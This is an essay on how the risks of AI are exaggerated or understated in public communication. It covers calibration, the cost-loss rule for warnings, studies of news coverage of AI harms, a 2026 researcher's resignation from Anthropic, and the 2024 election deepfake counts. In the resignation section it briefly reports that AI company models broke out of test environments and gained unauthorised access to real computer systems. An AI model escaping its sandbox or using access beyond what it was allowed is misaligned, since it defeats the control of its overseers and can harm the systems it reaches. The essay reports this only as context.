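# Exaggerating and Understating the Risks of Present-Day AI in Public Communication

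## What it means to exaggerate or understate a risk

Most people learn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) from journalists, the companies that build it, public officials, researchers and campaigners. The dangers they describe range from a chatbot's bad medical advice to human extinction, and they disagree about how serious these are. A speaker exaggerates a risk by presenting it as more likely, larger or sooner than the evidence available at the time supports, and understates it by presenting it as less likely, smaller or later. Exaggeration frightens people needlessly, diverts money and may make people slower to believe the next warning. Understatement leaves them exposed to harm they could have avoided.

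Near-term risk means harm from AI systems in use now or expected within a few years. Long-term stakes are the slow, cumulative or future effects of AI. The most extreme is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk became a subject of public argument in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article for the British magazine Prospect, Ball recounts that Coxon accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him with a number.

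### Probability, severity, number and time

A complete statement of a risk gives the probability of the harm, its severity, the number of people it would affect and the time span. Speakers can get any of these wrong, often by leaving one out.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This specifies the severity, the number of people and the date, but "could" fits a chance of one in a million as well as a near certainty. Hubinger put the probability at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, which makes the claim complete, whether or not the figure is right. A journalist who attached Hubinger's figure to Coxon's date would more than double the yearly risk without changing the percentage, because the end of the decade was about four years away when Coxon wrote, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years.

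Writers misstate the severity of a risk mostly through loose vocabulary. In the philosophical study *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found writers on both sides using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. A cyberattack that shut a country's hospitals for a week would be a catastrophe by most people's standards without threatening human survival. A reader who sees the three words used as synonyms may take evidence for the risk of such an attack as evidence for the risk of extinction, or may dismiss the risk of an attack along with that of extinction.

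To judge the number of people harmed, readers need a denominator, which is the total number of people, uses or events from which the harms were counted. Three accidents a year at a road junction would be alarming if a thousand cars used it and reassuring if ten million did. Leaving out the denominator usually exaggerates the risk. Giving only the rate can understate it. A company can call a problem rare because it affects one user in a thousand, even if the product has a hundred million users and the problem therefore affects a hundred thousand people.

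People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. A traveller who has just read about a plane crash, for example, may fear the flight more than the drive to the airport. A speaker can therefore mislead an audience about how likely a harm is by telling one vivid story, even if the story is true.

### Wrong, unsupported or insincere

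Critics of a warning often make three charges without distinguishing them: that it was wrong, that the speaker had no support for it at the time, and that the speaker made it in bad faith. Jones (2026) makes all three within a few paragraphs of *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull The Plug. Jones complains that Coxon offered no evidence, writes of the industry's earlier alarms that "None of that has come to pass", and calls the industry's predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Any one of these charges could be true while the other two were false, and each needs a different kind of proof.

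It is easy to check a flat prediction against what happened next. Jones recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to see the end of spam within two years, and spam is still here. Probabilities are harder to check this way. In the short fable *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a shepherd boy announces a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing, and decide that his probabilities are wrong and that he is an alarmist. But the boy expected no wolf nineteen times in twenty, so finding none is almost no evidence against him.

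Observers can test a speaker's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days to which she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. The test needs a long run of forecasts about similar events, which warnings about deepfakes or job losses may eventually supply but warnings about extinction cannot. This is part of the objection that Daniel Lemire, a software researcher, raises in *Fear Is Not an Argument* (2026). He calls the statement that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable", while allowing that it might be true.

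A false alarm is a warning followed by no harm, such as a smoke detector going off over burnt toast. A miss is a harm that came without adequate warning, such as a downpour on a picnic after a forecast of sunshine. A forecaster who wants fewer of one must usually accept more of the other. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will raise some false alarms, because an event with a probability below 100 per cent will sometimes not happen.

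Some apparent false alarms were real dangers that people averted because they were warned. This is the prevention paradox, in which a warning that works can later look mistaken. (In epidemiology, the phrase has an older meaning, that most cases of a disease arise among the many people at modest risk.) If a town piles sandbags along its river and stays dry, for example, residents may complain that the work was unnecessary. Lemire cites the Year-2000 bug, the fear that software storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the millennium. Programmers spent years on repairs, and little broke. We can't tell from that outcome alone whether the warnings were exaggerated or the repairs worked. We would have to look at what happened to the systems that nobody fixed.

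Whether a claim had support depends on the evidence and arguments available when it was made, so a lucky guess lacks support even if it comes true. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about AI without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. The definition covers unsupported promises and, by the same logic, should cover unsupported fears. Rigorous theory also counts as support under this definition, and disputes over AI risk tend to stall on this point.

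Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, and then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the pairings they examined were contradictory, against 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. Yet the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks superintelligent AI is impossible to control permanently. They agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from failures. So when a critic says there is "no evidence" for a danger, the critic may mean that nobody has observed it, while the person giving the warning is relying on an argument about causes. Both can be sincere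 and well informed, so it is more useful to ask how good the causal argument is.

To fear-monger is to deliberately arouse more fear than the evidence warrants, so the word carries a charge of bad faith, which is the hardest charge to prove. The White House has used the word about AI warnings. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng lists reasons a developer might want people afraid, including that investors may value a technology powerful enough to destroy the world and that heavy regulation may burden competitors. But he concedes that any one person's motives are "hard to guess", and says he therefore prefers to argue about policies. The opposite camp gives much the same advice. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, a reply titled *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering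 by AI leaders to increase status* grants that executives may exploit talk of danger, but points out that their scheming has no bearing on how smart machines would behave. That seems right, and for the same reason, a warner's evident sincerity is not evidence of danger.

### When a warning is worth heeding

Weather forecasters have a standard rule, the cost-loss rule, for deciding how likely a harm must be before a warning makes sense. If a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 5%.

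| | Harm would come | No harm would come |
|---|---|---|
| People take the precaution | 1 | 1 |
| People do nothing | 20 | 0 |

The expected loss from doing nothing is 20 times the probability of the harm. The precaution costs 1 whatever happens, so it is worth taking when that probability is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. In general, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss from the harm, C/L.

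If the chance of harm is 10 per cent, doing nothing costs 2 on average and the precaution costs 1, so each heeded warning gains 1. Over ten such warnings, people spend 10 and can expect to avert one loss of 20. Nine of the ten warnings are false alarms, but giving all ten was still correct. The prevention paradox makes the record look worse. If the precaution always prevents the harm and outsiders see only whether harm occurred, they will count all ten warnings as false alarms.

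Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who leave their work for an hour, at $10 each, lose $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The ratio is 0.1, so an honest boy should cry out at a 10 per cent chance of a wolf, even though up to 90 per cent of his cries might then be false alarms. The villagers in the fable stopped responding at a false alarm rate of about 67 per cent. Roulston and Smith argue that an honest boy with good forecasts could therefore have been ignored, just as Aesop's liar was.

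The calculation should include the possibility that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. Suppose the run of 10 per cent warnings is followed by a warning of a 50 per cent danger. Doing nothing would mean an average loss of 10 and taking the precaution a loss of 1, so heeding this warning gains 9. If the earlier false alarms have halved the chance that people heed it, the expected loss is half of 9, or 4.5. Ten earlier warnings, all heeded, gained 10 in total, so the community is still ahead. If four had been enough to halve people's response, the gain of 4 would not cover the loss, and every further grave warning that met the same response would add another 4.5 to it. Whether the earlier warnings do more good than harm therefore depends on how quickly trust declines and how many serious dangers lie ahead.

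Roulston and Smith built this erosion into the rule by assuming that fewer people comply when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, the share who comply equals the warning threshold, so if forecasters warn at a probability of 60 per cent, 60 per cent of people act. Forecasts of every probability are also equally common. When precautions cost little, the best threshold is about 58 per cent, far above the cost-loss ratio and close to the 60 per cent that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. The advantage of a higher threshold nearly disappears when confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very impatient with false alarms. Such an audience acts only on near-certain forecasts, so raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5 per cent. The model therefore gives forecasters little reason to keep quiet about a rare disaster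 to protect their credibility.

They also admit that the true relation between false alarms and compliance is "poorly understood", not least because people watch what their neighbours do. They would prefer forecasters to state the probability and let listeners decide. Anyone who issues only a yes-or-no warning has already guessed the audience's costs and how many false alarms it will tolerate.

The rule has gaps that matter for AI. It ignores the harm of worry. If each alarm does its hearers 0.5 units of harm through worry, whether or not they act, the threshold rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent. If the worry does 1.5 units of harm, a warning about a 10 per cent danger does more harm than good. The rule also ignores who bears the loss. Suppose the people who must take the precaution would bear only 5 of the loss of 20. The precaution is then worthwhile for them only above 20 per cent, so they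 can reasonably ignore a warning of a 10 per cent danger, even though heeding it would benefit the community as a whole. An AI company that must delay a product to protect strangers is in roughly that position.

Irreversible harm is a more serious difficulty for the rule, which works on averages and so assumes that there will be a next time. One premise that Koçak and colleagues extracted from Yampolskiy's interview is that existential risks allow no second chance, whereas people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity. LeCun replies that development is gradual and that countermeasures appear as problems do. If Yampolskiy is right, the loss becomes enormous and the probability needed to justify a precaution falls towards zero. With a loss of 20,000, for example, a probability of 0.005 per cent would justify a precaution costing 1. Nobody can check a probability that small against experience,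 so the rule would support almost any warning about extinction, including foolish ones. It then gives little guidance, and people have to argue about the probability itself.

### Four views of AI warnings

There are four broad views in the public debate about how people talk about AI risk. They concern different questions, and many writers hold more than one.

Some argue that warnings about AI are exaggerated. Ng says that scenarios in which AI decides to take over come more from science fiction than from science, and that exaggerated fears do real harm. Albergotti (2026) argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, a column for the news site Semafor, that blindly believing the people who say AI could kill us means missing real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. Ball objects more to who gets to frame the question than to the probabilities. He says the industry has imposed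 the extinction story and journalists have taken its expertise for granted.

Others hold that speakers play down present harms. The law professor Ryan Calo made this argument in Undark in 2023, after technology executives and scientists signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He listed neglected harms, including biased and erroneous outputs, surveillance, lost jobs and energy use. Society could in theory attend to both, he wrote, but money and attention are finite. The claim that talk of existential risk lowers concern about present harms is known as the distraction hypothesis. Swoboda and colleagues examined each premise of one version and found the causal links weak. For instance, investment in AI surged alongside talk of extinction, but the success of ChatGPT explains both more simply, and more investment need not mean less work on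 present harms.

On a third view, the public and its leaders neglect the long-term stakes. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, contrasts experts who sound reasonable and have been wrong about AI for a decade with experts who sound insane and have been right. People with a good record should be heard, but it is less clear how much that record supports their warnings, since someone can forecast the pace of progress well and still judge poorly whether it will end in disaster.

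The fourth view is that frightening claims serve as advertising. Its best-known statement comes from Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology who coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. As *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises his argument, critics of a technology often hype it to make its dangers look larger, producing criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". Vinsel faults these critics for taking a company's sales claims at face value and turning the promised wonders into threats, thereby vouching for the product.

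In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) gives the example of Jeff Merkley, a US senator who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma holds that such software can never do what its makers claim. A law based on the senator's fear might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants, and it would make the makers' claims more credible. Sharma describes this as regulating "wishful worries" while the "actual agonies" continue, and wants critics to ask first whether a product works at all. Vinsel has since similarly criticised progressive academics for studying the latest hyped technology when older ones are doing the harm they say they care about, according to *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary on the website of NEPC, an American education policy centre.

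By 2026 the meaning of "criti-hype" had shifted. Jones uses it for the industry's own warnings, in which a company boasts by acting as its own critic. Many writers now make that accusation without using the word. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes it in the business magazine Fortune. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes it from the socialist left and adds that the extinction story distracts from damage already under way. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that where tobacco companies met unwelcome evidence by sowing doubt, AI companies flood the public with possible future risks.

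The industry version does not easily explain people who give up something to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about its dangers, and Coxon resigned his post. Calo's essay shows how the view can still hold in such cases. He believed that most signers of the 2023 statement were sincere, yet he wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing". A warning can help sell a product even if its author doesn't intend it to, and a critic who says only that has not accused anyone of bad faith.

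## Why the news reports AI events more than long-term stakes

Journalists report only a few of each day's events. Their criteria for choosing, which media scholars call news values, favour some kinds of risk over others. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge drew up the best-known list in 1965. They argued that an event is more likely to become news if it is unexpected, negative and easy to interpret, if it involves powerful people, and if reporters can present it as the actions of individuals. It is also more likely to become news if it begins and ends between one edition and the next. For example, newspapers ignore a dam during the years it takes to build, then cover its inauguration.

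A chatbot giving a named patient dangerous advice on a particular day meets most of these criteria, while a slow decline in how well young doctors diagnose without software meets almost none. The decline has no date or culprit, and an editor can hold the story for a month without losing anything, so the day's events tend to displace it.

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic news reports, which present an issue through a particular case, from thematic reports, which describe the trend, its causes and its context. A journalist could cover lost jobs by profiling one translator whose agency closed, or by reporting translators' earnings over ten years. Iyengar found that American television news in the 1980s covered crime and terrorism mostly through episodic reports.

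The two ideas suggest that AI news will cover the present more than the future, and events more than trends. These are separate predictions, because a trend can be under way now and an event can concern the distant future. Researchers have gathered much more quantitative evidence on the first prediction than on the second.

### What newspapers covered before and after ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined the 208 articles in which AI was a central topic in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Ninety per cent focused on the present, usually on products already in use, and only five dealt solely with the future. Five of the 208 mentioned the fear of mass job losses, and few mentioned a threat to human existence. More than half discussed AI's technical shortcomings, a quarter discussed bias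 or inequality, and a fifth discussed surveillance or privacy.

This is good evidence that the three papers favoured the present. It is weaker evidence that they favoured events over trends, because the coders recorded the period an article covered but not whether it reported a single event or a wider pattern. An article about bias in hiring software concerns the present whether it follows one rejected applicant or analyses a decade of data. The papers also neglected hopeful futures as well as frightening ones. About 41 per cent of the articles compared the present with the future, and most of those said AI would improve.

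The sample also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and comes from a quiet period between a 2019 peak in the three papers' AI coverage and a surge in 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. It found that media attention rose tenfold in the six months afterwards. Journalists linked AI more closely with danger and gave more space to experts and political leaders, as Galtung and Ruge's claim that news favours powerful people would predict. Some of the fear was older, since *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which analysed 30 years of news, had already found more talk of losing control of AI than in earlier decades.

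Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made a much larger count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024, and used the language model GPT-4o to extract the harms each one reported. Of these articles, 16,312 (38 per cent) reported at least one harm. The last column of the table is calculated from those totals, and one article can count in several rows.

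| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% | 19% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | 13% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, emotional harm | 14.2% | 5% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, toxic speech | 8.3% | 3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 3% |
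| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% | 1% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about one in fourteen articles that reported harm, and in about one in thirty-six AI articles overall. Economic risks, including job losses, appeared in 25 per cent of the articles that reported harm. This suggests that the news paid much more attention to jobs than Vicsek and colleagues found in 2021–22, although the category is broader than mass unemployment and the samples differ.

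Environmental harm ranked last, below extinction, even though AI already uses electricity and water. A preference for events might explain this, since environmental damage builds up gradually and rarely has a date, but a simple preference for the present can't. The sample ends in October 2024, so the ranking may have changed since.

Allaham and colleagues defined twelve categories of risk but ranked only six, because GPT-4o identified the others too unreliably. The dropped categories included the concentration of power, which many people would count among the most serious long-term stakes. They could retrieve only 26 per cent of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample probably under-represents subscription newspapers. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning outlets did (in 9.1 per cent of articles, against 6.8 per cent) and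 environmental risk less often (0.7 per cent, against 2.4 per cent).

### What a count of incidents can show

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects news reports of harm in a public database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software groups the reports into events and labels each one an incident if AI has caused harm or a hazard if it plausibly could. By the end of June 2026, the database held about 16,000 incidents and hazards. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that these are probably only a subset of those worldwide. The database omits harm that journalists don't report, and the AI Incident Database, a separate project, warns that outlets' political leanings, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes may all affect which incidents get reported.

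According to the OECD, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if journalists covered 50 incidents among 500 AI events one month, and 100 among 2,000 in a month a few years later, the number of incidents covered would have doubled while their share fell from 10 to 5 per cent. Someone could make AI coverage look increasingly alarming by quoting only the number, or increasingly complacent by quoting only the share.

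The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reported events into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. A theme's share of coverage can shrink even as the number of incidents in it grows. TIME reported that incidents involving malicious uses of AI, such as scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, faster than any other kind. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

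A count of incidents is also a poor measure of scale. TIME's comparison left out the sexualised images that users made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after an update in late December 2025. By one estimate, Grok was producing 6,700 of them an hour. A database might record these images as one incident, or as several if different governments responded, and readers could not learn from either count how many women and children the images depicted.

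Anyone who cites the OECD's total number of AI hazards as a count of dangers will overstate the danger, because its software also gives that label to systems meant to prevent harm. In June 2026 it labelled as a hazard a German system that watches swimming pools and alerts lifeguards to people who may be drowning. The automatic explanation was that the system "could plausibly lead to preventing harm". The software gave the same label to a Mexican student project to predict forest fires.

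Other entries show how a risk that would take years to unfold can become news when a government announcement or official report gives journalists a same-day event to cover. One covered Finland's plan to bring AI into its whole public sector by 2031, affecting about 700,000 employees. Another covered a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that AI investment could be a bubble.

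### Do frightening headlines show fear-mongering?

A team at Rutgers University judged the press more harshly. For *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the researchers collected nearly 70,000 AI headlines from Google News, dating from November 2020 to February 2024. People read a random sample of 12,000 and judged 1,284 of them (10.7 per cent) fear-inducing. The researchers call this share "extremely significant" and conclude that headlines contain an unreasonable amount of negative emotion. In the abstract of the journal version, which appears in Rutgers' *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025), they describe public fear as disproportionate to AI's documented capabilities.

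The labels can't support that conclusion. The annotators marked a headline as fear-inducing if it evoked fear, worry, anxiety or concern. They did not check whether the story was exaggerated or whether anyone meant to frighten readers. A headline reporting that a faulty system had led to a wrongful arrest should worry readers, and it might be accurate. The researchers' conclusion depends on separating justified concerns from hyped ones, which they leave to future work.

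Their list of words that promote fear has the same problem. It includes "warns" and "risk", but also "bias", "AI ethics", "AI safety", "AI regulation" and "responsible AI". A headline announcing a new university course in AI ethics contains one of these terms but would frighten hardly anyone. The annotators also put in the fear class a headline about OpenAI's aim to use Microsoft's money to build AI as smart as humans. OpenAI had announced that aim, and investors might have read the headline as good news.

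The researchers assume that AI is no more dangerous than a mathematics textbook, because any harm depends on how people use it. If that were right, most fear of AI itself would be excessive by definition. To argue that a small share of headlines matters, they compare it to a pinch of cyanide in a bowl of rice. The comparison works only if a frightening headline does great harm to its readers, and the researchers can't establish that by counting headlines.

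Automatic scoring is also inconclusive. One program classed about 40 per cent of the Rutgers headlines as negative, but the average scores from three others were mildly positive in two cases and slightly negative in one. The researchers also trained models to detect fear and suggested that universities could use such tools to flag news articles. They tested the models on a set in which half the headlines were fear-inducing, compared with only about one in nine in the hand-labelled sample.

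One of the better models caught 84 per cent of the fear-inducing headlines and wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 typical headlines, it would flag about 90 correctly and 160 wrongly. Mistral, a model that flags fewer headlines, would flag about 70 correctly and 20 wrongly, but would miss more than a third of the headlines that people found frightening.

*Riding AI to Utopia or Dystopia?* (2026), a later study using similar methods, found much more positive coverage. Researchers scored 50,000 headlines published between November 2023 and February 2025. More than 80 per cent of those about education were positive, as were about 75 per cent of those about careers. Headlines about society were more evenly split. But the researchers sampled equally from five chosen subjects and left out the 63 per cent of headlines that fitted none of them, so the results don't describe AI news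 as a whole. The scores also measure tone rather than accuracy, so a headline that understates a risk by praising an AI tutor that doesn't work would still count as positive.

### Why so much coverage is favourable

Other counts also suggest that news coverage of AI is not mainly alarmist. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) found that 19 per cent of 91,930 AI articles mentioned any negative impact. This is half the 38 per cent that Allaham and colleagues found, which shows how much the result depends on the sample and method. The search terms for the lower figure included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which may have brought in articles that had little to do with AI. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) scored nearly 8,000 early headlines about ChatGPT and found that 19 per cent were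 negative and 43 per cent positive.

What the news reports about AI depends heavily on whom reporters quote. Vicsek and colleagues divided sources into those with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers describing their own systems, and those without one.

| Sources in the article | Number of articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
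| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

These differences are large, but the sources may not have caused them. A reporter covering a product launch rings the company, while one investigating a wrongful arrest rings the lawyer, and the two articles would differ in tone whomever they quoted. The newspaper also mattered. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38 per cent in the New York Times still emphasised costs, often because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves, compared with 7 per cent in the Wall Street Journal.

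News values help explain why companies get so much of the coverage. A product launch has a date, a spokesperson and a claim of novelty, and the company sends these to reporters in a press release. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those eight emphasised AI's downsides. A preference for events can therefore make coverage either too reassuring or too alarming, depending on who produces the events.

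### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is an example of a long-term warning reaching the news through an event. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of text. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, quotes much of the thread, including Coxon's claim that AI executives soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. He thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

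*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon also argued that private companies should not make such decisions alone. An accurate summary of the posts would include the argument about competition as well as the warning of extinction.

*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, said that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September, according to paddo, the first post had 169 million views, though X counts repeat views by the same person. By comparison, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had given way to "shiny products" got about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million.

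Those earlier resignations also had a date, a named insider and a quarrel with a powerful company. News values may explain why all three resignations became stories, but not why one drew 28 times the audience of another. Paddo attributes the difference to the replies. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of extinction risk exceeded 10 per cent, was one of several researchers who responded. The Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution. Paddo writes that the companies' staff had stayed silent in earlier cases.

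That is plausible, but other things differed too. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, which suggests he briefed the paper in advance. During the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. With only three resignations to compare, we can't say how much each factor contributed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but that was on 13 September, too late to explain the first 100 million.

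Much of the argument that followed was about Coxon himself. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Paddo says he worked there for four months but also that he joined in July, which can't both be right. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and this became the headline of Kanchwala (2026), *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. A reporter can check such details in an afternoon, even though they can't establish how dangerous AI is.

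The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the prediction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), written after Coxon appeared with the CNN presenter. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks, noting that Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people there believe but less well placed to say whether they are right, and he complained that the media rarely make that distinction. Jones likewise accused journalists of repeating round-number estimates of extinction risk without asking how anyone had arrived at them.

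In the Fortune column *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not told people what to do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, but that is for governments and companies to carry out and gives ordinary readers little to act on. Among politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders responded by saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, although according to paddo he was already drafting one.

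Hubinger's reply also contained a claim that reporters could have pursued without settling the odds of extinction. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Aligning superintelligence means getting an AI that far exceeds human abilities to act as its developers intend. Hubinger leads this work at Anthropic, and his claim concerned its present state. Journalists could have asked the company what the work still lacked, who was checking its progress and what the company would do if it failed. They could have asked again six months later, without a new resignation to prompt them.

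## Warnings that deepfakes would swing elections

Nearly half the world's people could vote in 2023 or 2024, soon after ChatGPT and its rivals had made it cheap to produce convincing text, voices and pictures. Many commentators expected deepfakes to influence the results. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. Unlike predictions of extinction, these forecasts were about events with set dates, so researchers could compare them with what happened.

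### What people predicted for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI and elections, quotes a 2023 prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a 2024 remark that anybody who wasn't worried was not paying attention. It also cites a large survey in which 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 79 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

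Not all of these warnings were forecasts that the 2024 results could refute. The Forum was ranking disinformation from every source over the next two years, and it wrote "could". The researchers reported how worried they were, which isn't a prediction. But anyone who seriously used the word "Armageddon" was predicting effects large enough for observers to notice.

Some forecasts were much milder. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American elections, expected generative AI would probably introduce no new risks in 2024 but might amplify existing ones. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, had already argued that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. They could point to precedents. In 2019 OpenAI held back its most capable GPT-2 models partly because people might use them to generate misinformation,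 and similar fears about deepfakes before the 2020 American election largely did not come true.

### What the counts found

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tracked these elections through its security research centre, CETaS. *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024) reports that by May 2024 CETaS had found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections. That is 17 per cent, but the 112 included elections not yet held, so the share among completed elections must have been higher. The count covered any attempt to interfere, whether or not it succeeded.

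CETaS later counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. The American campaign produced far more, though still a moderate amount, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's review of CETaS's final report. In January 2025 Stockwell told a parliamentary committee, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, that CETaS had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any 2024 result. CETaS had urged regulators to act quickly before the British vote, so it had no obvious interest in finding that little had happened.

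In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their own prediction by examining all 78 cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were attempts at political deception. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases, although a separate German Marshall Fund list begun in September 2023 had only 133 entries.

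Other researchers and fact-checkers measured how much of the misinformation they found involved AI. Simon and Altay bring together these figures:

| Source of the count | What it covered | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Fact-checkers in Bangladesh | Items they checked | 1.9% |
| News Literacy Project, US | Election misinformation it logged | About 6% |
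| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during elections worldwide | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

The agreement between these counts is reassuring, but most of them cover only what fact-checkers noticed. A fake good enough to fool everyone would not appear as AI in any of them. Like the OECD's count of incidents, they also measure scale poorly, because they count items rather than viewers.

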